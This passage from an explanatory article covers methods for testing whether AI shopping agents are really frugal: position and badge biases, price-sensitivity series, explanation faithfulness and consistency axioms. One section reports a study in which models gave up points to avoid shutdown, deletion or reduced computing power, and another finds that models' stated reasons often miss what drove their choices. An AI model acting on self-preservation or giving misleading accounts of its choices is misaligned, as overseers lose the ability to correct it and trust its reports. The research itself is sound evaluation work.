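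The same defence applies to position, up to a point, because an agent could treat a high rank as a sign of quality. The researchers didn't tell the agents that the order was random, but in one version of the prompt they told them to ignore position and judge products only on the listed details. An agent that followed this instruction would have stopped relying on rank. With that prompt, the top-row coefficient was still 1.039 for Claude, 0.977 for GPT-4.1 and 0.420 for Gemini.

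The instruction didn't remove the position effect, but it may have weakened it. Allouah and colleagues report no statistically significant difference in the position coefficients for Claude or GPT-4.1. But Claude's top-row coefficient fell by 0.211 from 1.250 with the ordinary prompt, a drop more than three times its standard error if the two estimates are independent. For GPT-4.1 the drop was 0.099, with a 95% interval from a drop of 0.23 to a rise of 0.03, which is compatible with no change and also with a reduction of about a fifth in the odds.

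### The same products without the screenshot

The researchers also gave the agents the listings as a ranked text file with no images, and position still affected their choices. Being first in the list rather than last multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 7.5 for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 2.9 for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third place, which doubled the odds. Telling the agents to ignore position again left sizeable effects. Because the bias appeared without images, it can't be only a fault in how the models read them.

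In this experiment, the agents also behaved differently with text than with screenshots. The text version randomised positions, prices and tags in the same way, but the Overall Pick tag raised Claude's probability of choosing a product from 10% to 58.4%, compared with 24.3% with screenshots. The sponsored tag lowered GPT-4.1's probability from 10% to 1.8%, compared with 8.0% with screenshots. The missing photographs may explain part of this, since an agent with less information could reasonably rely more on tags. Even so, a measurement of GPT-4.1's aversion to advertising in one format would be very inaccurate for the other.

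### Measuring a bias in money

A log-odds coefficient doesn't say whether a bias is large enough to threaten a claim about values. For frugality, the natural comparison is with price. In the ACES model, multiplying a product's price by λ changes its score by *b* × ln λ, where *b* is the price coefficient. Moving the product to the top row adds the row coefficient, *r*. The two changes cancel when

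λ = exp(−*r*/*b*)

With Claude Sonnet 4, a product moved from the bottom row to the top could cost about 2.1 times as much (exp(1.224/1.623)) and keep the same odds of being chosen. The multiple is about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and about 1.17 (exp(0.344/2.190)) for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The doubling is partly an extrapolation. The experiment drew its price changes from a distribution in which only about 1% of products cost more than twice their original price, so the estimate depends on the assumption that log-odds vary with the logarithm of price. The comparison also holds for smaller savings. In the specification, the plain headphones cost $40 and the better pair $50. For Claude, that saving is worth 1.623 × ln(50/40), or about 0.36 in log-odds, and the top row is worth 1.224, so position would count for more than three times as much as the saving. For Gemini, the saving is worth 0.49 and the top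 row 0.344, so the saving would count for more.

Claude Sonnet 4 is hard to call frugal on these figures, although it did respond to price in the expected direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less influenced by position but not by badges, since the Overall Pick tag was enough to offset a 138% price increase.

Price equivalents can also show that a visible position bias is harmless because it is small next to the attribute that matters. In one prompt, Allouah and colleagues told the agent to ignore position and described the user as price sensitive. Claude's top-row coefficient was still 0.602, enough to multiply the odds by 1.8. But its price coefficient had grown in magnitude to −5.644, so the top row was now worth only about 11% of the price. The priority on price came from the prompt, however.

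A high price equivalent can mean that an agent has a strong bias, a weak response to price, or both. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, position was worth at most 3.2% of the price for the price-sensitive models and 14% for GPT-4o mini, but more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models that largely ignored price. The tester should therefore report the position and price coefficients along with their ratio.

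### Colour, size and type

ACES changed products' positions and tags but not their appearance. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested appearance in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, using a method they call VAF, for visual attribute factors. They saved real pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR, picked the first item on each page as the target, and changed only its styling. The 48 variants fell into eight families: background colour, text colour, typeface, font size, position, card size, sharpness, and order in the list. Four agents scrolled through each page and clicked on an item, 50 times per variant. The main measure was the share of trials in which the agent clicked the target.

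A coloured background raised this share by an average of 11.7 points across seven colours. For OpenAI's computer-using agent, the average share over the five sites rose from 36.4% on the original page to 49.6% with an orange background. Larger cards also attracted more clicks. Moving the target down the list usually reduced its clicks, and placing it in a sidebar reduced them further, to 5.5% for the OpenAI agent. Whether the sidebar counts as an irrelevant change is contested, however, because websites often put advertisements there.

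Blurring the product image rarely mattered, but blurring the whole card cut clicks sharply in nearly every setting. This difference is a useful check on the method, because a blurred card hides the price and description, and an agent should respond to losing that relevant information.

Yu and colleagues conclude that font styling and text colour have minor effects. That may be true on average, but it doesn't show that these changes leave an agent's choices unaffected. With 50 trials per version and a click rate around 35%, the 95% interval for a difference extends about 19 points either way, so a single comparison could easily miss a 10-point effect. Averaging over agents can also hide effects that differ between them. For UI-TARS 7B, a small open model, a 24-pixel font raised the target's share of clicks more than any other variant, from 25.6% to 40.9%. The largest of 48 effects tends to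 be overestimated, so this result needs a fresh set of runs, but it gives little reason to treat font size as harmless.

The study also risks false positives. Four agents, five sites and 48 variants allow up to 960 comparisons, and the researchers marked individual results as significant at the 5% level in one-sided tests. Dozens would pass by chance even if styling had no effect. The broad patterns for background colour and card size are more convincing than any single result because they recur across agents and sites.

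### Newer models and longer searches

Most of these web agents are now old. In a later poster on ACES, Allouah and colleagues include Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, all from late 2025. They report the same general pattern, with position effects that differ between models, a penalty for sponsored products and a boost for endorsed ones, but they give no coefficients, so readers can't tell whether the biases have shrunk. Rios-Sialer and colleagues included 2026 models and found order effects that differed widely within the Claude family, but they used written questions rather than web pages.

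Some experiments do not find a strong position bias. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) used randomly ordered options as a check, and most of the models spread their choices almost evenly over the positions. Human participants showed more bias than the models. In another condition, the most popular options moved to the top, so an agent that favoured early positions would have looked like one that followed the crowd. The random order was necessary to separate these explanations, and it would also be necessary in a test for conformity on a shopping site.

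Reasoning effort, the amount of work a model does before it answers, may account for some of the disagreement. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 sessions with five language models and compared them with field data on human shoppers. Position effects on the final choice were concentrated at lower reasoning effort. ACES left out reasoning modes, partly because they are slow, so its coefficients may overstate the bias of an agent that reasons at length. Testers should therefore report the reasoning setting with any invariance result and repeat the test at any other setting that users will have.

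Wadi and Ma also analyzed which listings an agent inspected separately from which one it chose. The agents searched more widely than people, but were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the results. An agent that always chose the cheapest headphones it had seen could still miss the cheapest pair available if it never opened that listing. In ACES, every product was visible in one screenshot, so this couldn't happen. On a longer page, the tester should log which products the agent looked at, then evaluate its choices against all the products and against only those it had seen.

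## Testing whether the choice follows the attribute the value is about

An agent's choices have to change when prices do before we can call it frugal, even if it passes every invariance test. An agent that always buys Sony headphones passes these tests because it buys them from the top or bottom row and on a white or orange page. But it would also buy them at $40 or $400, so it isn't frugal. An agent that picks at random between two pairs isn't frugal either, and it also passes because each pair gets about half the purchases in every version of the page.

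In 2020, *Beyond Accuracy*, by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software that includes these two kinds of test. One test replaces a city's name in a tweet about an airline and checks that a program still gives the tweet the same sentiment, positive or negative. Another, which the paper calls a directional expectation test, adds an insult to the end and checks that the program doesn't rate the tweet as more positive. For a web agent, the tester also needs to know the size of the response, because almost any shopper will respond to price a little.

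### Raising the price in steps

In the specification for frugality, a plain pair of headphones costs $40 and a pair with ten more hours of battery life costs $50. To measure the response to price, the tester keeps the plain pair at $40 and raises the price of the longer-lasting pair from $40 to $60 in steps. The tester runs the agent a few hundred times at each step and plots how often it buys the plain pair. Everything else stays fixed or appears in random order.

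The first step is a control in which both pairs cost $40. The plain pair saves no money here, so an agent that still prefers it to the better pair must be responding to something else.

A simple model of the results is

log-odds of buying the plain pair = *b* × saving − *c* × extra hours

where *b* is the pull of each dollar saved and *c* the pull of each hour of battery life. The tester has to vary the hours as well as the price to estimate both. The two pulls cancel when the saving equals (*c*/*b*) × extra hours, so *c*/*b* is the agent's exchange rate, in dollars per hour. The table shows an invented agent with *b* = 0.15 and *c* = 0.05, choosing whether to give up ten hours.

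| Saving on the plain pair | Log-odds | Share of runs in which the agent buys it |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −0.5 | 38% |
| $5 | 0.25 | 56% |
| $10 | 1.0 | 73% |
| $20 | 2.5 | 92% |

This agent values an hour of battery life at about 33 cents, so it starts to favour the plain pair once the saving passes $3.33. It also meets the specification, since it buys the plain pair more than 70% of the time when the saving is $10 and more often as the saving grows.

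How much of one attribute an agent will give up for another can undermine a claim about its values, even when it responds to each attribute in the expected direction. All three models in the main ACES experiment were less likely to buy a product as its price rose. But Allouah and colleagues also calculated that if a product's rating rose by a tenth of a star, a seller could charge Gemini 2.5 Flash 28% more without losing sales, Claude Sonnet 4 35% more and GPT-4.1 67% more. A frugal shopper might reasonably pay something for quality, but it is hard to call an agent frugal if it would pay two-thirds more for a tenth of a star.

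### Pages with one cheapest product

The tester should also include pages where one product is cheaper than the rest but otherwise identical. An agent that chooses a different product has either misread the page or based its choice on something other than price, though choosing the cheaper one can't establish that an agent is frugal.

Allouah and colleagues ran this test with eight copies of the same listing. On some pages, one copy was 1%, 5% or 10% cheaper. On others, every price varied at random with a standard deviation of 30 cents. In a separate test, one copy was rated 0.1 higher. The prompt didn't specify which attribute to prioritise. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model failed to choose the best copy. A model choosing at random would fail 87.5% of the time.

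| Model | 1% cheaper | 5% cheaper | 10% cheaper | All prices vary slightly | Rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7 | 36.8 | 32.5 | 8.3 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0 | 6.5 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o | 25.8 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 17.4 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 12.6 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
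| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Newer models mostly did better, but Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the better-rated product four times as often as its predecessor. It almost always chose the cheapest product when a single product was discounted by 1%, but failed to do so 8.3% of the time when all eight prices varied. Those failures probably lost little money, because with a standard deviation of 30 cents, the lowest of eight prices is about 17 cents below the next lowest on average, and often much less. A tester should report the money lost as well as the failure rate.

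The agents' accounts of their misses fell into three groups. Some agents treated all eight copies as identical, and they were the only ones that clearly failed to read the page. Others identified the best copy but bought another without saying why. The rest gave a reason, for example that they had chosen the "standard" price or that the lower price might be a display error.

The tester can separate reading failures from choices by rerunning the same pages with an instruction to buy the cheapest copy. If the agent now succeeds, it could read the prices in the first run but didn't act on them. ACES included a similar check, although with ordinary products instead of identical copies. When the prompt stated a budget, every model except Claude Sonnet 3.5 always found the one product within it.

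### Separating frugality from badge-following

An agent that buys cheap headphones with a best-seller badge could have chosen them for the price or the badge. A two-by-two design separates these explanations by showing the product at a low and a high price, each with and without the badge.

Suppose two authorised dealers sell the same headphones. One always charges $50 and has no badge. The other dealer, the target, charges $45 or $55, with or without a best-seller badge. The order is random, and a notice on the page explains that the site assigns badges at random. The target's share of purchases should follow a different pattern under each explanation.

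| Explanation | $45, badge | $45, no badge | $55, badge | $55, no badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price alone | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Badge alone | Near 100% | About 50% | Near 100% | About 50% |
| Both count | Highest | High | Lower, or higher if the badge outweighs the price | Lowest |
| Position or chance | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |

The $55 target with a badge is the most useful case because frugality and badge-following predict opposite choices. It is informative only when compared with the $55 target without a badge. Gebreegziabher and colleagues couldn't make that comparison because their badges never moved.

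An agent might also use the badge only to break ties. It would then look frugal in all four cases, so the tester should add a fifth in which both dealers charge $50. An agent that chooses on price alone would split its purchases evenly, while one that uses the badge to break ties would buy the target nearly every time.

Real results will probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the target's shares are 90%, 80%, 45% and 25%, in the order of the table. The badge has nearly the same effect at both prices in log-odds, adding about 0.9 when the target is more expensive and 0.8 when it is cheaper. In percentage points, it adds 20 when the target is more expensive but only 10 when it is cheaper, mainly because the cheaper target's share is already close to 100%. The $10 change in price is worth about 2.4 in log-odds, so the badge is worth roughly $3.50 to this agent. The agent follows price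 more than badges, but it would still waste a few dollars of the user's money on a randomly assigned label.

### Prices, ratings and nudges in ABxLab

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) crossed these cues on a much larger scale. They ran more than 80,000 trials across 17 models using ABxLab, MIT's tool for altering web pages. The agent received two product pages in separate browser tabs, as text without images, and had to add "the best product" to the cart. The products came from the same category, with ratings at most 10 points apart on a 100-point scale and a price gap of at most 50%.

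The main experiment used 50 pairs and ten "nudges", short sentences the tool inserted below a product's title. They ranged from "This product is a best seller!" to a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. Each nudge appeared on the first product, the second or neither, which made 1,500 trials per model. So, as in the two-by-two design, the cheaper product had the nudge in some trials and not in others.

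The researchers then repeated the experiment with new pairs that had equal ratings, and again with the same pairs after making their prices equal too. They also gave the original 1,500 trials to 30 people, who made 50 decisions each. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen, for six of the models and for the people.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Nudge | Nudge, equal ratings and prices |
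|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 65.6 | 6.4 | −6.4 | 23.9 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Humans | 5.0 | 9.4 | not tested | 9.9 | not tested |

When ratings were equal, Llama 4 Maverick looked extremely frugal. When ratings differed, its response to price was less than half its response to ratings. Both results are accurate, but a tester who ran only the pairs with equal ratings would have greatly overstated how much price matters to this agent when it must trade price against quality. The instruction may have increased the weight on ratings, since an agent told to find the "best" product has a reason to put quality first.

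When prices were set equal, the products that had been cheaper lost their advantage in every model, so the agents had been responding to the displayed price and not to some other feature of cheap products.

GPT-4.1 Nano shows why sensitivity and invariance should be tested together. It barely responded to price, rating or nudges because it nearly always bought the product it viewed first, an effect of about 90 points, compared with 4 points in humans. Many other models began to favour the second product once ratings were equal.

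Cherep and colleagues describe the agents as strongly biased choosers because the agents responded to these cues much more than people did. That conclusion fits the order effects better than the price effects, since taking the cheaper of two similar products is often sensible when their ratings are equal. The weaker human response isn't obviously the right standard, and the human estimates are also imprecise. Only the nudge effect was statistically significant in people, so their true responses to price, rating and order could be noticeably larger than estimated or close to zero.

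Two of the ten nudges, "This product qualifies for free shipping" and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", are relevant to a frugal shopper because they offer real savings if true. The second was one of the most effective. It raised purchases of consumables such as cookies and cheese by 41.9 points on average, which may reflect thrift, but it also raised purchases of durable goods such as mirrors and cameras by 37.2 points, even though few people need two of them. A tester studying frugality would have to analyse these offers separately from the best-seller message.

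### A value or a simple rule

An agent that buys the cheaper of two equally rated products almost every time might be weighing costs and benefits and strongly favouring savings. It might instead be following a rule such as "take the higher rating, or the lower price if the ratings are equal". Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents use a hierarchy of this kind, with ratings first, then prices, then nudges. In their data, each cue usually had a stronger effect on the choice once the cues above it were equal.

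A model that adds up the cues would produce a similar pattern. A nudge that adds 1.5 to the log-odds of choosing a product raises its chance from 50% to 82% when nothing else separates the two options. If the other product has a much better rating and the nudged one starts at 5%, the same nudge raises its chance only to 19%. Nudges therefore look stronger after matching even if the agent gives them the same weight in both cases. The original pairs and those with equal ratings also contain different products.

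Offering larger savings can help distinguish the explanations. An agent that puts ratings strictly first will never accept a slightly lower rating to save money, whereas one that weighs ratings against price will switch if the saving is large enough. Cherep and colleagues didn't run exactly this test, but they sampled additional pairs to cover small and large price gaps. Being cheaper increased a product's chance of being chosen, but once it was clearly cheaper, further reductions added little.

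This threshold casts doubt on the claim that the agent is frugal, but doesn't refute it. An agent that already buys the cheaper product 95% of the time can't choose it much more often when the saving grows. The tester can make the choice harder by giving the more expensive headphones ten more hours of battery life. An agent that gives up those hours to save one cent is minimising the price, which is a poor way to look after the user's money.

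Another test changes how the price is displayed while keeping the cost the same. One shop might list two litres of milk at $4, while another lists one litre at $2.50. If the user needs two litres, the first option is cheaper, but an agent that looks for the smallest number after a dollar sign will buy the one-litre carton and then need another. A frugal agent should choose the lower total cost however the price is displayed. Strong sensitivity to displayed price is good evidence that the price affects the choice, but attributing frugality also requires results from tests in which the option with the lowest displayed price is not the cheapest for the user.

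The user-profile experiments in ABxLab support the idea of switch-like rules. For six models, Cherep and colleagues added a short description of the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user doesn't trust recommendations from experts". The stated preference then dominated the agents' choices, and the other attributes largely lost their effect. The nudge effect almost disappeared when the user distrusted experts, while agents followed the nudge nearly every time when the user valued experts. A weak response to price in the main experiment therefore needn't mean that a model can't use price, since one sentence about the user could be enough to make price decisive.

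### Responding to the amount or to the word

A similar test in a different setting shows how a significant response can still be hard to interpret. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) asked eight models to play a written game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty for the model, such as a period of shutdown, a chance of deletion or less computing power. In a sixth, choosing 2 earned the model free time. The researchers varied the intensity of the penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and collected 50 answers at each level.

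Intensity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and category. The researchers report that 15 of these had a switching point within the tested range, though their results table lists 16. A switching point is an intensity at which the model was equally likely to take the full points or give them up. Most of the other combinations showed little or no response. Gemini Pro 1.5 did not vary its behaviour in any category, so it would have passed an invariance test.

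A few responses were close to all-or-nothing. Claude Opus 4.1 took the three points when the chance of deletion was zero and refused them at every other level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took them until the chance reached 50%, then stopped. Both models responded to the stated risk, but Opus's behaviour fits the rule "never accept a chance of deletion", while Sonnet's suggests the size of the risk mattered.

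GPT-4o's answers changed significantly with the length of the shutdown, but the fitted curve implies that it took the three points only about 10% of the time even when the length was zero. Most of the effect apparently came from the mention of shutdown. A shopping agent would behave similarly if it bought a product because the listing contained the word "discount", whatever the saving. This is why the price series for the headphones starts at a saving of $0.

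Mikaelson and colleagues classed only 5 of the 48 combinations as meaningfully coherent, but their criterion may be too strict. Their two highest categories required the response to move in one direction at every step. With 50 answers per level, a measured share near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so a steady underlying trend could easily appear to reverse somewhere among 11 levels. Sonnet 4.5's response to losing some of its capabilities ran from 0% to 100%, but they classed it as weak because it was "unstable". For the headphones, it would be better to fit a curve and test whether the data depart from it by more than chance would explain.

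The researchers also tested whether models avoid shutdown only to earn points in later rounds, by telling them that this was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses barely changed, which counts against that explanation for Gemini. GPT-5's response to capability restrictions was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers take as partial support for the explanation. But the estimated effect fell only from −0.20 to −0.16, and the researchers collected 10 answers per level instead of 50, so the smaller sample could account for the loss of significance.

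These were hypothetical costs in a text game, so they are not direct evidence of how an agent shops, but the same method can be used with shopping agents. If an agent might be buying cheap headphones because it expects the user to need the money for something else, the tester can state that this is the user's only purchase and check whether the agent still prefers the cheap pair.

### What the agent's reasons add

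Web agents usually write down reasons as they work, and testers would save a lot of effort if those reasons were reliable. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) measured how closely such reasons match the attributes that predict a model's choices. They asked four models, each with and without extended reasoning, to choose between written descriptions of two drugs, policies or software products. Every option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and each option was better than the other on at least one.

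For each model and subject, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the choices on 400 problems and used it to predict the choices on 100 others. The regression gave each attribute a weight, like *b* and *c* for price and battery life. It correctly predicted 80.4% of the new choices. The attribute with the largest predicted contribution matched the one the model named as most important only 61.0% of the time.

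Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a model could reasonably name either safety or efficacy if the two contributed almost equally to its choice. The stated and inferred attributes differed 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart. The models also hardly ever named a deliberately useless attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging. Their stated reasons are therefore informative, especially when one attribute clearly dominates.

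Freedman and Toni then removed attributes from 314 problems on which the regression and the model's own account disagreed. Removing the attribute picked out by the regression changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the one given in the model's account changed it in 36.0%. Some choices would have changed anyway, since across the whole study two answers to the same problem, with the attributes or options possibly reordered, agreed only about 73% of the time. Still, the regression was clearly better than the model's account at finding the attribute that mattered.

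In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles models favored in general with their choices in specific situations. They asked models 23 general questions, in ten wordings each, and then presented related scenarios. The probability of following a principle differed between the general question and the scenarios by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of this comparison because it mostly declined to take a side on the general questions.

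These averages probably overstate the inconsistency. In response to a general question, GPT-4.1 said it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. The researchers counted it as a deviation when the model refused to sacrifice two people to save five, although someone could hold both views. Another question was whether *people* put looks ahead of money when choosing a partner, which isn't about the model's own priorities.

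The dating scenarios show how an explanation can leave out a reason. As "Peter", the model chose a very attractive partner over one with a higher income. As "Kate", offered the equivalent choice between two men, it chose the one with the higher income and explained that Kate might prioritise compatibility and stability. It didn't mention gender, although the researchers had changed little else. An explanation like this can sound reasonable on its own, so a tester can notice the omission only by comparing the choices in both versions.

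The reasons shopping agents give need the same treatment. Cherep and colleagues used GPT-4o to code the agents' reasoning in ABxLab and found that the attributes mentioned broadly matched the measured effects, but the proposed hierarchy of ratings, prices and nudges was hard to see in that reasoning. Testers can still use a log to find misread prices or unexpected assumptions, such as the agents' suspicion in ACES that a low price was a display error. They can also use it to choose the next test. If an agent says it bought the $40 headphones because they were affordable, the tester can raise their price to match the $50 pair and run the agent again. If the agent still buys the plainer pair, which has ten fewer hours of battery life, it had some other reason for choosing it.

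## Testing whether the choices fit one ranking

A claim about an agent's values also predicts how its choices among different products will fit together. For example, headphones A might cost $40 with 20 hours of battery life, B $50 with 30 hours, and C $60 with 40 hours. If an agent buys A over B and B over C because it puts saving money first, it should also buy A over C.

A consistency axiom is a condition that a set of choices must satisfy for one ranking of the options to explain them. Transitivity is the best known, but economists have developed others for choices from longer lists and for choices about spending a budget.

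### Transitivity when choices vary between runs

Because web agents' choices vary between runs, the tester has to apply stochastic transitivity, which is transitivity for choice rates. Let *p*(A, B) be the share of runs in which the agent buys A when the page offers A and B, with the order counterbalanced. Stochastic transitivity comes in three strengths, all of which apply when *p*(A, B) and *p*(B, C) are both at least 0.5. Suppose *p*(A, B) is 0.70, *p*(B, C) is 0.65 and *p*(A, C) is 0.55. The first two rates meet the condition, so the tester can check *p*(A, C) against each strength.

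| Form | Requirement | Rate needed here | Result at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | *p*(A, C) is at least one half | 0.50 | Pass |
| Moderate | *p*(A, C) is at least the smaller of the other two rates | 0.65 | Fail |
| Strong | *p*(A, C) is at least the larger of the other two rates | 0.70 | Fail |

The agent's majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C, but the strength of its preferences is odd. If each product had a fixed score and the log-odds of choosing one product over another depended only on the difference between their scores, the odds of A over C would equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. That gives (0.70/0.30) × (0.65/0.35), or 4.33, so the agent would choose A over C 81% of the time. The agent might instead be overlooking a ten-hour difference in battery life and noticing a twenty-hour one.

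The weak form is enough to support a claim that the agent leans towards cheaper headphones. The strong form matters if the tester wants to use one set of scores to predict how often the agent will choose each product, or how many dollars a feature is worth to it.

These tests need many runs. With 100 runs per pair, the 10-point gap between 0.65 and 0.55 has a standard error of about 7 points, so the moderate form's failure could be chance. With 400 runs, the standard error falls to about 3.4 points and the failure is clear.

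An agent that fails the strong form may still have a ranking in each run. Random utility models assume that utilities vary randomly and that the chooser always picks the option with the highest utility. If each option's utility is a fixed score plus noise, and the noise is drawn independently from the same distribution for every option, the choice rates satisfy the strong form. Without those conditions, the rates may fail even the weak form. For example, an agent might use the ranking A, B, C in a third of its runs, B, C, A in another third, and C, A, B in the rest. It would then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Condorcet described this pattern in voting in 1785.

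A mixture of rankings can't explain every set of choice rates, though. A single ranking can produce at most two of the choices A over B, B over C, and C over A, so under any mixture the three rates add up to at most 2. In the headphone example they add up to 1.80 (0.70 + 0.65 + 0.45), which a mixture could produce. Rates of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.70 add up to 2.50, so no mixture could produce them if the same mixture applied to all three pairs.

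### Adding a product that is worse than the others

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between two options to stay the same when a third is added. Suppose the agent buys A in 60% of runs and B in 40%, so the odds of A over B are 1.5. The tester then adds a $55 pair with 15 hours of battery life, which costs more and lasts less than either. If the agent now buys A in 40% of runs, B in 55% and the new pair in 5%, the odds of A over B have fallen to 0.73, and the choices violate the axiom.

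The conditional logit that Allouah and colleagues fitted to the ACES data assumes that the ratio of two products' probabilities of being chosen depends only on those two products' scores. If that assumption is wrong, the price equivalent of a top-row position could change with the other products on the page.

The tester has to choose the third product carefully. Sen's objection applies to a suspicious listing, because the agent could infer something about the shop from it. A near-copy of A is also a bad choice. If an agent buys A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the tester adds A in another colour, an agent that doesn't care about colour may buy each version of A 30% of the time and B 40%. The odds of it choosing the original A over B would halve, even though its choices are still coherent.

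### Spending a budget

An agent shopping for groceries chooses quantities as well as products, so the tester can vary the prices and see how the agent divides a budget. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends such tasks for evaluating language models because the tester can check the choices against each other without knowing the right answer.

Suppose that on Monday coffee costs $2 a pack and tea $1, and an agent spends $20 on eight packs of coffee and four of tea. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it spends $20 on four packs of coffee and eight of tea. Tuesday's basket would have cost only $16 on Monday, so by choosing Monday's basket the agent revealed a preference for it. But Monday's basket would have cost only $16 on Tuesday, so by choosing Tuesday's basket the agent revealed the opposite preference.

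These choices violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference. The axiom says that if an agent has revealed a preference for basket X over basket Y, directly or through a chain of other baskets, it must not choose Y when X costs less than Y. Afriat's theorem, published in 1967, states that a finite set of choices satisfies this axiom if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains them all, meaning that each chosen basket has the highest utility of any basket within the budget. Andrews points out that, as a result, if an agent passes this test, no further test of the same choices can rule out utility maximisation.

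The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious a violation is. To calculate it, the tester multiplies every budget by a factor *e* when working out which other baskets the agent could afford, and finds the largest *e*, up to 1, at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget, so the index is 0.80. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a score of 0.95 means some utility function ranks every chosen basket above any basket more than 5% cheaper. The paper also describes the Houtman–Maks index, which is the largest share of the choices that are consistent with one another, and the money pump index, which measures how much money a trader could extract by exploiting the contradictions.

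The efficiency index can equal 1 despite a violation if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews shows that drawing the prices at random avoids this when the agent spends its whole budget. A bigger problem for measuring frugality is that the test treats whatever the agent spent as its budget and ignores any money left over. The tester should therefore count unspent money as another good, priced at $1 per dollar.

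### What a random agent would score

A pass is informative only if an agent without a ranking would probably have failed. Suppose an agent flips a coin to choose within each pair of products A, B and C. Two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles, so the agent's choices are transitive 75% of the time. With four products this falls to 37.5%, with five to about 12%, and with six to about 2%. A test with three products is therefore very weak unless the tester repeats it with many different sets.

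An agent that chooses by coin flip can still pass after thousands of repetitions, because its choice rates for all pairs approach 50%. Rates of 50% satisfy the weak, moderate and strong forms of stochastic transitivity, as well as independence. The tester should therefore also require choice rates clearly different from 50%.

Budget tests can be even easier to pass. In the coffee and tea example, an agent that picked a random point on each budget line would satisfy the axiom eight times out of nine. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give a similar example in which 82% of the possible choices pass, and about 95% pass when they add a third good. They prove that, for a fixed number of budgets and under mild conditions on prices, this share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. A weekly shop with dozens of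 products could therefore satisfy the axiom whatever the agent bought. A test with two or three goods and many overlapping budgets is much harder to pass.

This is one reason to be careful with an experiment that Andrews cites. GPT-3.5 had an average efficiency index above 0.997 on four kinds of budget task and outscored human subjects, but the tasks used two goods and relatively few budgets.

### Rankings that have nothing to do with the value

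Even a demanding test shows only that some ranking fits the agent's choices. Suppose product A always has a best-seller badge, B a smaller "popular" badge, and C none. An agent that picks the product with the best badge will choose A over B, B over C, and A over C, so its choices are transitive. If A is also the cheapest and C the most expensive, a frugal agent would make the same choices, even though the first agent never looks at prices. An agent that ranks products by brand would also pass the test.

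The tester can distinguish these explanations by moving the badges, so that the only badge is on A when it appears with B, on B when it appears with C, and on C when it appears with A. An agent that follows badges will now choose in a cycle, while a frugal agent will still choose A over B, B over C and A over C. The tester should also compare the agent's ranking with the one the claimed value predicts. A consistent preference for C over B and B over A would be good evidence of a ranking but strong evidence against frugality.

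### Twelve models choosing portfolios

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026) is the broadest recent test of these axioms on language models. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios described by expected return (2% to 18%) and standard deviation (10% to 55%), a measure of risk, and had to answer with a single letter. For the seven models with public weights, the researchers read each letter's probability directly from the model's internal scores. The other five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For most tests of these five, the researchers estimated the probabilities from repeated answers, except where Google's interface supplied them.

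Six indices, each from 0 to 1, measured consistency.

| Index | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether the model answers with one of the listed letters | 0.758 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Whether two identical portfolios are equally likely to be chosen | 0.000 (three models) | 0.836 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Monotonicity | Whether the model favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
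| Continuity | Whether gradually improving a portfolio takes the model through a point of indifference | 1.000 | 1.000 |
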